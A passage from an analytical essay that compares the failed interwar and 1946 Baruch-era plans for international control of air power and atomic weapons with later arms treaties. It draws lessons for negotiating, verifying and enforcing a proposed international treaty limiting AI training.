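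By then it was also doubtful that the force could beat a great power. Noel Baker's thousand aircraft were meant to police a disarmed Europe. Once it was clear that Germany and Italy would not join, Charlton called for a force one-third larger than the biggest national air force, or about 3,000 aircraft. After the Munich conference of 1938, he admitted that it might need five to seven years to become efficient, and he supported British rearmament. A small force would have been enough once states had given up their bombers, but they were unlikely to do so before the force existed to protect them.

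The idea came back during the Second World War. *Air Power for a United Nations* (2021), a chapter of Zaidi's longer history, finds that its American supporters included a lobby that wanted peacetime work for the enlarged aircraft industry, and that many British supporters hoped Britain and the United States would police the world together. The planners of the United Nations adopted the idea at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944. The Charter turned it into an obligation for members to keep national squadrons ready, close to what Cecil had suggested in 1922.

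### Baruch and the veto

Lilienthal's board designed the Atomic Development Authority to give early warning of a violation but proposed no penalties. According to OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Department of Energy history, the board deliberately left penalties out because they would have suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union.

Baruch put penalties at the centre. In his speech of 14 June 1946 he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and listed the offences that the treaty should cover:

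- possessing or using an atomic bomb
- possessing or separating material suitable for one
- seizing a plant that the Authority owned or licensed
- interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one

Baruch left the penalties to be set in the treaty, and suggested that it might hold individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the punishments possible under his plan included atomic attack.

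Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can order sanctions or military action only if none of its five permanent members votes against it. A permanent member could therefore block its own punishment, or an ally's. Baruch wanted to remove this veto for atomic violations only. He argued that the bomb "does not wait upon debate", and estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could make a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

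Gromyko replied that the veto "should be retained in any circumstances", as The Press' *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946) reported. His own plan called violations a crime against humanity but left the penalties to each country's domestic law. That might have worked against a rogue scientist, but it would have left a government that cheated to punish itself.

The Soviet Union had a serious reason to keep the veto. Most UN members were friendly to the United States, and without a veto they could have legally authorised a war against the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe quote the Soviet adviser Skobeltsyn, who expected any controlling organisation to be "in reality, probably… American".

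The plan, in a document held by the National Library of New Zealand, also barred governments from using a veto to obstruct inspection. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, conceded in December 1946 that the veto would not apply to the daily work of the control bodies, but the Soviet Union would not give up its veto over punishment. On the day of the vote, Gromyko complained that the veto proposals were "tantamount to a revision of the Charter", according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946).

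### Was the veto beside the point?

Several prominent Americans thought Baruch should not have made the veto an issue. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if the control system broke down, cooperation in the United Nations would too, so a veto would make little difference. Wallace wrote to Truman that once a country had violated the treaty, the others would be free to take whatever action they thought necessary, up to declaring war.

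Abolishing the Security Council veto would have removed a legal obstacle to punishing violations, but it could not have made punishment certain. If the Soviet Union had seized a plant in 1955, the veto would have deadlocked the Council, and the United States and its allies would have had to decide whether to fight. They would have faced the same decision even if the veto had been abolished and the Council had voted for action.

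Baruch still had a case. A veto could have protected a small country that cheated with a great power's support, and the others might well have punished such a country if the law had allowed it. The Charter's limits on self-defence were also an obstacle. It permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and seizing a uranium plant is not obviously one. UNAEC's report tried to fill this gap. Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, which reproduces a newspaper account of the vote, explains that under the report a grave violation "might" give rise to the right of self-defence. A clear rule would have made it easier for hesitant governments to help. Baruch also believed that the public had lost faith in treaties that renounced weapons without enforcement, and the experience of the 1930s supported him.

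On balance, Wallace and Lippmann were right about the most important case, a violation by the Soviet Union or the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch may have left himself little room to compromise by telling the public so often that his demand on the veto was essential. The United States would have lost little by dropping the demand, but doing so would probably not have produced an agreement. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and Molotov directed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

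### Calls for preventive war, 1945 to 1949

Some people wanted to use force before there was a treaty to violate. Zaidi and Dafoe list generals such as Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favoured force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The political scientist James Burnham proposed in 1947 subverting the Soviet state, and bombing its military targets if that failed. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum threatening to drop American atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan.

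In 1936, the philosopher Bertrand Russell had wanted to give a world government sole control of air warfare. He now urged the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. According to one listener, he argued that a war between two nuclear powers was bound to come and would be far worse than an American attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

The United States was poorly equipped for such an attack. It had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and had trouble assembling and delivering them. Planners did not know where many of the targets were, and the Soviet atomic facilities were widely scattered. A few raids would probably have started a general war. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate that the Soviet Union would have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. Millions of Soviet citizens would have died, along with hundreds of thousands or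 millions of people in allied countries and tens of thousands of American troops.

The American public was tired of war and wanted its soldiers home. Officials were also complacent about the country's nuclear monopoly. One war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956, and many policymakers were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Zaidi and Dafoe think a strike might have become a realistic option if the government had been more alarmed and had known where the Soviet plants were.

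The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even while it alone had the bomb, which makes Baruch's threat of certain punishment less credible. Once his plan was complete, the United States would have had no bombs. To punish the Soviet Union, it would have had to invade with conventional forces or rebuild an atomic arsenal first. But openly seizing an international plant would have been a much clearer provocation than a secret programme that American officials did not expect to succeed for years, and it might have united countries that had no wish to start a preventive war.

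### Enforcement in an AI treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is unusually explicit about punishment. A government that suspects another of cheating notifies it, and the accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, for a challenge inspection of the suspected site. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Meanwhile, officials from other countries may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the violator to surrender its AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

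The Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of its own sites and findings against it. Gromyko wanted the same protection in 1946. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own verification, with access to everything the treaty's technical body collects.

They also allow roughly what Wallace described. Any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions" without the Council's approval. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, the member must try measures such as sanctions first. It must publish its aims and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or try to change the regime. The other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action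 afterwards, but again by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a ruling against its own attack.

Two great powers can enforce this system together against most countries. Between those two, it amounts to permission for each to act alone against the other's violations, under rules of conduct. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, and a promise not to retaliate is much harder to believe from a nuclear power whose data centres have just been bombed. Scher and colleagues reply that clear rules strengthen deterrence, and that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to act. That may be true, but Swanwick's objection applies here too, because a government that expects a strike has a reason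 to hide its work or finish it sooner. Some strategists would rely on threats of sabotage without any treaty, which carries the same risk.

### How long a violator would need

To stop a violation through punishment, other governments have to detect it, confirm it, agree on a response and carry it out before the violator finishes. Baruch thought they would have up to a year. The table shows how long training runs of different sizes would take on H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed.

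| Size of training run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft's ban) | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

If the accused used all the time allowed for an explanation and the host used its full 24 hours, at least six days would pass between the first complaint and the inspectors' arrival, even if the Council decided at once. In six days, 100,000 chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the legal limit. That would be a serious violation but probably not a catastrophe, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low. The breakout time depends on how much computation superintelligence requires. If it takes 10²⁸ operations, a violator with 100,000 chips would need years,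 which would give the world time to respond. If better methods reduce the requirement to 10²⁶, the violator would need a month.

A violator has to trade speed against secrecy. A government that expelled the inspectors from a giant data centre could train quickly, but everyone would know the same day. A hidden cluster of 320 chips might escape notice for years, but it would need about 25 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The hardest case is in between, such as 10,000 smuggled chips that inspectors take nine months to find.

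Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that breakout could be too fast. Dismantling the existing chips and the factories that make them might make breakout take a decade or more, but the world would lose the AI services it already uses. They chose to keep the chips and are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the treaty would be enough.

### Which punishments could arrive in time

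Economic sanctions are usually too slow. The League of Nations imposed them on Italy in November 1935, after it invaded Ethiopia, but left out oil, and Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital the following May. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran accepted detailed limits in 2015. A ban on chip sales also works slowly, because the violator keeps the chips it has. The ban would matter more against a country whose violation required several years and a steady supply of new hardware.

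If chips stopped working unless other countries renewed their licences, those countries could punish a violation much faster by refusing to renew. With weekly renewal, a violator with 100,000 chips could perform at most about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations before they shut down. But the violator would still have the chips and could have spent years looking for a way to run them without a licence.

The cheated country could also resume its own development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this response for a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start of the pause, the follower would need twelve months to catch up in secret, because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. But compute keeps growing during the pause, and after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months. If inspectors took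 four months to notice, the leader would have eight months to respond to cheating that began at the start of the pause, but less than two months if it began two years later.

In Gan's main example, the two countries have reason to keep the agreement for only about 19 months, because after that the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months. Gan applies the test to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a verified pause from 2035 to 2040, much longer than either period. The numbers are illustrative and rest on assumed values for winning and losing. The more reliable finding is that a pause becomes harder to enforce as computing power accumulates, so a treaty that also limited the production of new chips would last longer.

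A government can credibly threaten to answer a violation by resuming AI development if it thinks it could survive the resulting race. A government that believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone would gain nothing by building it too, so it would have to rely on stopping the violator. The same belief would make its threat to bomb a data centre more believable, though hardly less dangerous.

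Military force could destroy a data centre within hours, but the attacker would have to act during training, because the violator could store a finished model almost anywhere. The attacker would therefore have to go to war over a training run that had not yet harmed anyone, on evidence only a few days or weeks old. Even then, the violator might already have copied the partly trained weights to another site, where it could continue training if it had more chips.

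## Whether better-designed plans could have succeeded

Baruch could have given his plan a timetable and dropped his demand on the veto. The delegates at Geneva could have found a better test for a bomber than its empty weight. But these changes would have helped only if the governments had been willing to accept a sound plan.

Take some invented numbers for 1946. Suppose there was a 5% chance that Stalin would accept any plan that stopped his bomb programme, a 30% chance that Washington would really give up its bombs, and a 20% chance that two willing governments could agree on terms as lopsided as Baruch's. The chance of success was then

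0.05 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.3%.

A perfect design would have raised the Baruch Plan's chance of success to 1.5%. Keeping the original design but making each government 80% likely to accept would have raised that chance to about 13%. These estimates treat the quality of the design and each government's willingness as independent, though a fairer plan might have made both governments more willing. Still, at these odds, a better plan would almost certainly have failed too.

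### Why the atomic plans failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had enough causes that removing one would not have changed the result. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have produced an agreement.

Stalin was probably the largest obstacle. He ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and he does not seem to have feared the bomb or an arms race, because he expected to catch up or to compensate with larger armies. His cables suggest that the later Soviet concession on inspection was a debating move. Molotov, the foreign minister, proposed it to him after the Americans attacked the Soviet proposals for not mentioning international control. The historian David Holloway, who discusses the cables for the Wilson Center, thinks Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, which meant criticising Baruch's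 plan while offering a coherent alternative. Craig and Radchenko's history likewise treats Gromyko's proposal of June 1946 as propaganda, and perhaps also as a way to learn more about the American programme.

The cables date from late 1946, when relations were already bad, so they are weaker evidence of what Stalin would have accepted a year earlier. But the order to build a bomb came before any American plan.

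American officials were also in no hurry to make concessions, because many expected a long nuclear monopoly. General Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. As late as 1948 he compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. He also believed that the United States and its allies could buy up the world's good uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that they controlled 97% of its output. But the Soviet Union found uranium in occupied eastern Germany and in Czechoslovakia. It could also afford a bomb programme. By one estimate that Zaidi and Dafoe cite, a programme that cost as much as the American one would have taken about 7% of Soviet economic output in 1946.

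In *The Quick and the Dead*, Williams (2005) quotes Baruch's view that America could get what it wanted by insisting, because "we've got it and they haven't". That was a reasonable bargaining position only for someone who believed Groves's longer forecast for the American nuclear monopoly over Bush and Conant's forecast of three or four years.

Meanwhile the American and Soviet governments were quarrelling over Poland, Romania and Germany, and in March 1946 Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past the agreed withdrawal date. Truman had offended Moscow by cutting off lend-lease, the American programme of wartime aid. These disputes made each side trust the other less and made the bomb look more useful.

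Espionage further reduced the chances of agreement. In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies in Canada and the United States had sought atomic secrets. Historians disagree about how much this changed American policy towards Moscow, but Zaidi and Dafoe find that support for international control fell sharply among officials and the public. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer, who had supplied most of the ideas for the original plan, was urging the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

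### Was a deal ever possible?

Joseph Lieberman, later a US senator, argued in a 1970 history of the negotiations that Moscow might have felt secure enough to admit foreign inspectors if the United States had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. Wu calls this a hypothesis that nobody could prove or disprove at the time. The later Soviet documents count against it. The idea also had a limited test in December 1945, when Byrnes agreed to recognise the Soviet-backed governments of Romania and Bulgaria once they had added a few opposition ministers. At the same meeting Stalin accepted a UN commission on atomic energy, which was a small concession, and he went on building his bomb.

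Zaidi and Dafoe list several changes that might have made control possible and call them the "most distant counterfactuals". The table gives a rough judgement of how distant each one was.

| Change | How it might have helped | How remote it was |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union accepts a junior position, perhaps because Stalin dies in late 1945 | New leaders might have given up the bomb for better relations | His death was quite possible, but such a change of policy was unlikely |
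| Fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia | Each side would have had less need of the bomb | Remote, since one side would have had to give way |
| Equal conventional and atomic forces | Both could have given up the same things | Impossible before the Soviet Union had a bomb |
| Leaders who feared the arms race far more | The risks of control would have seemed smaller | Some advisers thought this way, but few leaders did |
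| The United States stops the Soviet programme by force or threats | Washington could have dictated the terms | Remote, for lack of bombs, targets and public support |

Stalin was 66 and apparently ill in the autumn of 1945, and the historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that his successors might have been more accommodating. When Stalin did die, in 1953, the new leaders sought calmer relations with the West, but they tested a hydrogen bomb within six months. The comparison is imperfect because they had an arsenal to protect by then, but it suggests that even a friendlier Soviet government would have wanted the bomb.

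If Roosevelt had lived, he would probably have handled atomic policy differently from Truman, but this might not have made international control much more likely. Roosevelt had rejected Bohr's advice to approach the Soviet Union, and Craig and Radchenko think Truman was at first more open to cooperation than Roosevelt had been at the end of his life.

Most of these changes would have removed only one obstacle. A more accommodating Soviet leader would still have faced an American government that wanted to give up its bombs only as the last step. A smaller agreement, such as a temporary halt in bomb production, would have required less of both governments, but Washington could not have checked Soviet compliance without the inspectors Stalin refused.

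### How the American offer was made

American policymaking made a difficult negotiation worse. Groves controlled most of the secret information about the bomb and used that control to win arguments. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard doubted his forecast of a long monopoly, but the secrecy rules kept them from making their case properly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff formally complained that Groves was withholding intelligence from them.

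Military planners' January 1946 plan for attacking seventeen Soviet cities called for 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve. The United States had between seven and nine that year, depending on the count. None of the bases in the plan had pits for loading atomic bombs or anywhere to store them. Truman did not know how many bombs there were either when he approved an offer to give up the American stockpile, and he was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947.

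It is hard to say which way better information would have pushed him. Officials who knew the true figure might have thought they were giving up little, or they might have decided to build more bombs before negotiating.

Secrecy also failed to keep useful information from the Soviet Union. In August 1945, with Groves's support, the US government published the Smyth report, an account of how the bomb project had worked. Wu, in 1972, thought the report contained too little to help a rival. But later research cited by Zaidi and Dafoe shows that the Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies, and that it helped Soviet engineers.

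Nobody was clearly in charge of the policy. Bush complained to Stimson in November 1945 that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular". Byrnes tried to run atomic diplomacy himself and left out powerful members of Congress, who then undermined him. He created Acheson's committee partly to keep the subject inside the State Department. Groves tried to replace Lilienthal's board with advisers of his own choosing, and the State Department later tried to do the same to Baruch's team.

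Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch assured the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosure without safeguards, and no agreement without the consent of Congress. The committee's chairman then promised to confirm him without a hearing. These promises were a sensible way to win the two-thirds Senate vote that any treaty would have needed, but they also made the offer less attractive to the Soviet government. The US Department of Energy history published by OSTI adds that Baruch feared the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which was already public, would limit his choices. He told officials that he would not be a "messenger boy" for it.

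Baruch staffed his team with friends and associates who knew little about atomic energy. The members of Lilienthal's board declined to work under him, partly so they could criticise him if they disagreed. Hancock, one of Baruch's deputies, thought scientists carried their inflexibility into politics. Truman had already shut out Oppenheimer, whom he called a "cry-baby scientist" after their first private meeting.

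Wu identifies another fault, perhaps the most serious, which is that nobody had the task of finding out what the Soviet Union might accept. Lilienthal's board worked out what an effective system would require and left its political feasibility to others, as did the UN commission's technical committee. The diplomats then treated the technical plan as fixed. Wu suggests that the Americans should have started from both sides' minimum requirements and looked for common ground. That might have produced a fairer plan, or shown earlier that no common ground existed.

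### Scientists and the public

The scientists who cared most about international control spent much of the decisive period campaigning for civilian control of atomic energy in the United States. In October 1945 Congress began to consider the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the military a large role in running the domestic programme. About thirty scientists went to Washington to lobby against it. The fight continued until Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, about seven weeks after Baruch's speech. The historian Barton Bernstein concludes that in 1946 American scientists put far more effort into this campaign than into analysing their government's plans for international control.

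The bill also divided them, with Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer in favor and most junior scientists opposed. Supporters of the military in Congress tended to oppose international control as well, so the domestic fight probably made that issue more partisan.

The final act put civilians in charge but forbade the government to share information about industrial uses until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that international safeguards were working. A ratified treaty would have overridden conflicting parts of the act. Soviet officials could still read the ban as a sign that Americans meant to keep their monopoly.

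Public opinion helped put international control on the agenda and then limited what the government could offer. Polls in September 1945 found strong opposition to sharing the atomic secret, even though about 90% of people expected other countries to build the bomb soon anyway. In October, 67% wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17% supported control through the Security Council. Public pressure also led Truman to commit to international control before Byrnes had asked Moscow for anything in return, which the historian John Lewis Gaddis thinks weakened the US bargaining position.

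By October 1947, two years before the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, about 60% of Americans believed it was mass-producing them. The public overestimated Soviet progress while Groves underestimated it, and secrecy made both mistakes harder to correct.

### Supporters who expected a refusal

Some of the plan's backers were comfortable with the prospect of a Soviet refusal. Zaidi and Dafoe find that officials who thought mainly in terms of national power supported international control because it was popular, it kept policy in their own department's hands, and it let them blame Moscow if the talks failed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that Baruch and his associates thought their plan was as far as the United States could safely go, and preferred no deal to further concessions. The historian Shane Maddock suggests that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. That probably goes too far, since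 Baruch kept much of a report whose drafters sincerely believed it could work.

Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on arms control at the State Department, later wrote that by January 1947 the American army had shrunk so much that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States "naked". If he was right, Washington's offer may have been sincere when Lilienthal's board drafted it in March 1946 but much less so nine months later, when UNAEC voted on it.

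### Aviation

A better-designed plan had more chance of succeeding with aircraft, at least before 1933. No power was racing to build a decisive secret weapon, and the German governments of the 1920s were weak and had reason to bargain. Holman notes that the economic crisis of the early 1930s also held down military budgets, which made disarmament look attractive.

But the same crisis helped bring Hitler to power. The Nazi party won under 3% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, five months into the Disarmament Conference. A preparatory commission had spent more than four years on a draft convention before the conference opened. If governments had settled the supervision of civil aviation by 1930, an agreement might have been in force before Germany decided to rearm. Hitler could still have left it, but only by breaking a treaty Germany had freely signed.

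Winston Churchill suggested in 1929 that the best opportunity had come ten years earlier, when the League's founders could have reserved air power for the League. The victors were then scrapping thousands of aircraft, and there was little civil aviation to supervise. But the US Senate rejected membership even in the League that the founders created, which had no forces of its own.

Supporters of international control were also attached to their own countries' air power. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a senior British minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He then spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing the world's air forces and putting civil aviation under international control. His government, however, was unwilling to stop bombing villages in the empire. Zaidi finds a similar attachment to national airlines during the Second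 World War. British internationalists wanted a powerful international body partly to protect British airlines from American competition. Most American internationalists agreed with their government and aviation industry that there should be as little regulation as possible. Each group favoured the system that would most benefit its own country's airlines, so a better draft could not have satisfied both.

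### Who would draft an offer on AI

The experience with atomic arms control suggests that the people who write an AI proposal should also help to negotiate it, and that someone should be responsible for working out what the other side can accept. Neither the United States nor China was well prepared for this in mid-2026, when Asia Society surveyed the agencies involved.

The US Treasury had a leading role because the dialogue had grown out of trade talks, but it had little experience with AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knew the most about testing models but had no power to regulate them. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office were competing for influence. China's foreign ministry could state principles but could not direct the ministries that regulate AI or plan the industry. China's closest equivalent to CAISI is a network of institutes, some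 of which test models, rather than a government agency.

Technical experts can also become politically suspect, as Oppenheimer's colleagues did. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as head of CAISI after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. A government that excludes everyone with ties to a leading AI company will have few people left who understand the strongest models.

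An AI treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so a president might again choose a negotiator to reassure sceptical senators. Byrnes's experience suggests involving senators early, before they have a grievance. Otherwise the president may have to appease them by having the negotiator propose terms that the other side is sure to refuse.

### What the negotiators may know

An American negotiator would need to know how strong the best unreleased models are, how far behind China is, and how confident anyone can be about either. The negotiator may not have access to some of this information. An executive order of June 2026 set up a secret benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities, and officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the order took effect. There is good reason to keep such a benchmark secret, because it could show an attacker what to aim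 for. But a negotiator who cannot see it would lack necessary information, much as the planners who asked for 196 bombs did.

A negotiator who expects a lead of eight months has much more reason to compromise than one who expects five years, so estimates of the lead deserve particular care. Groves's forecast of the American nuclear lead was wrong by a factor of about five, and he controlled the evidence that others needed to challenge it. A government could ask two teams with full access to the evidence to estimate its AI lead separately, then give the negotiator both estimates.

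### Companies and their staff

AI companies have the expertise that the atomic scientists had in 1946, and, like the mining industry then, they own what a treaty would restrict. According to Asia Society, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let CAISI evaluate their advanced models under voluntary agreements. The government therefore depends on them for much of its evidence. Their advice on whether a rule is workable may be both accurate and self-interested, so a government needs enough technical staff of its own to check it.

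Employees of AI companies can speak more freely than the companies can, and some have publicly called for help with verification. But they could be drawn into domestic disputes over licensing and liability, as the atomic scientists were over the May-Johnson bill, and have little time to examine what their government proposes to other countries. If the parties in Congress split over domestic AI regulation, they may split the same way when they vote on a treaty.

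### Telling a sincere offer from propaganda

The best test of a plan may be whether its proposer has prepared for the other side to accept it. In 1946 the American government had not decided when it would give up its bombs or how it would defend Europe without them. A government that offers to limit AI training should be able to say which projects would stop, which agency would admit the inspectors and what law would authorise them.

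Another test of a plan is whether its proposer would accept the same terms. Two years after Baruch demanded an end to the veto over punishment, a Senate committee reported that all the great powers would oppose losing their veto over the use of armed force, because none would let others send its troops into action without its consent. The committee was discussing enforcement in general, but its reasoning applied equally to Baruch's demand.

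Another test of a proposer is how it responds to a partial concession. A Soviet amendment would have let the control body make decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu thinks the Americans could have explored what that meant, but Baruch held out for his original terms. The Soviet government fails the same tests at least as badly, since it called for a ban on atomic weapons while rushing to build a bomb.

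None of these tests is conclusive, because a sincere but disorganised government can fail them all. Chinese researchers say, for instance, that they cannot properly assess a model's safety without access to it. Asia Society points out that officials in Washington can easily take this for an attempt to obtain American technology. Both motives could be present. The United States could learn more about them by offering to let the researchers test a model under supervision on American machines, which would satisfy a researcher who wanted to measure the danger but not one who wanted the weights.

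## What later arms treaties show, and where the comparison with AI fails

We cannot learn why arms-control plans fail from failed plans alone. The Baruch Plan imposed unequal obligations and intrusive inspection, lacked a timetable, and needed the consent of Stalin, who wanted his own bomb. Any one of these might have been enough to sink it, and we cannot tell from a single case which of them mattered. Hatz counts this among the limits of reasoning about AI from nuclear history. Later treaties help because several shared a feature with the failed plans and still worked for years.

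### What inspectors and satellites checked

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is at least as unequal as anything Germany rejected at Geneva. Five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 kept them. All other members promised never to acquire any, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate about disarmament. The IAEA, which opened in 1957, checks the members without weapons. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors audit the declaration by weighing and sampling the material, sealing containers and leaving cameras running between visits. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium. If the plutonium is ready for use in a bomb, they aim to detect the loss within about a month.

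The IAEA covers the whole world with a few hundred inspectors, whereas Lilienthal's board had heard that a single separation plant would need 300. The IAEA can do this partly because it counts material rather than trying to watch people, and partly because the weapons plants of the five nuclear powers are exempt from inspection.

Auditing declared material cannot reveal an undeclared plant. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in other buildings on the same site. Since 1997 about 140 states have accepted a protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. But the agency can work only where the host country lets its inspectors in. North Korea expelled them in 2002, left the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. After Israel and the United States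 bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, Iran kept inspectors away from them, and the agency could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium already enriched most of the way to bomb grade.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, still call the NPT a tremendous success by the standards of its time. Many people at the time expected 25 to 30 nuclear powers within a few decades, and there are nine today. Those forecasts may have been too high, and American alliances also limited the spread by giving countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb.

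The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement in May 1972 that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles and involved no inspectors. Missile silos are large and take many months to build, so each superpower could count the other's by satellite. Both promised not to interfere with those satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and both countries added thousands of warheads during the 1970s without breaking the agreement. SALT II, signed in 1979, therefore counted every missile of a given type as having several warheads if that type had ever been tested with several. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both governments largely observed it until 1986.

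The Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. Within about three years the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice, and lived beside one missile factory in each country. At Soviet missile bases, they had difficulty telling the banned SS-20 from the legal SS-25, which looked much like it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how experts solved this problem with radiation detectors. The two missiles carried different warheads, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons.

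The right to inspect expired in 2001, as the treaty provided. Russia later tested a banned cruise missile. The United States formally accused Russia of the violation in 2014, waited five years for it to comply, and left the treaty in August 2019. Inspectors might have missed the violation even if they had stayed, since they could inspect only listed sites. Both governments had also begun to worry about Chinese missiles, which the treaty did not limit.

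The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, had no inspectors either, and satellites were little help because a germ weapons laboratory looks like any other laboratory. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the leak only in 1992.

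In 1995 member states of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations, routine visits to laboratories, and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials said the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose trade secrets and biodefence work. A government could object to inspections of AI laboratories on similar grounds.

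New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, and the host country opened it with the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count the warheads without learning their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Russia refused to resume inspections in 2022, after invading Ukraine. It suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 but said it would respect the limits.

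New START expired in February 2026. According to *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), the United States and Russia reportedly agreed informally to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Russia had offered to keep the main limits temporarily, but the United States had preferred to seek a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper there was no dialogue. In late September, the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

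The tone has improved a little since then. On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO said that a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). Three days later, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026) reported that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. RIA Novosti and Blinova's outlet, Sputnik, are both Russian state media, and neither reported any new limit.

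These histories cast doubt on several simple explanations of why the 1946 plan failed. Nearly every country joined the NPT despite its unequal obligations, and a refusal to admit inspectors did not prevent SALT I. Soviet secrecy was not permanent, since Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections that Stalin would have found unthinkable. Good inspection is not enough to preserve a treaty once the parties come into conflict over something else, as they did over Ukraine.

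### Why some agreements last

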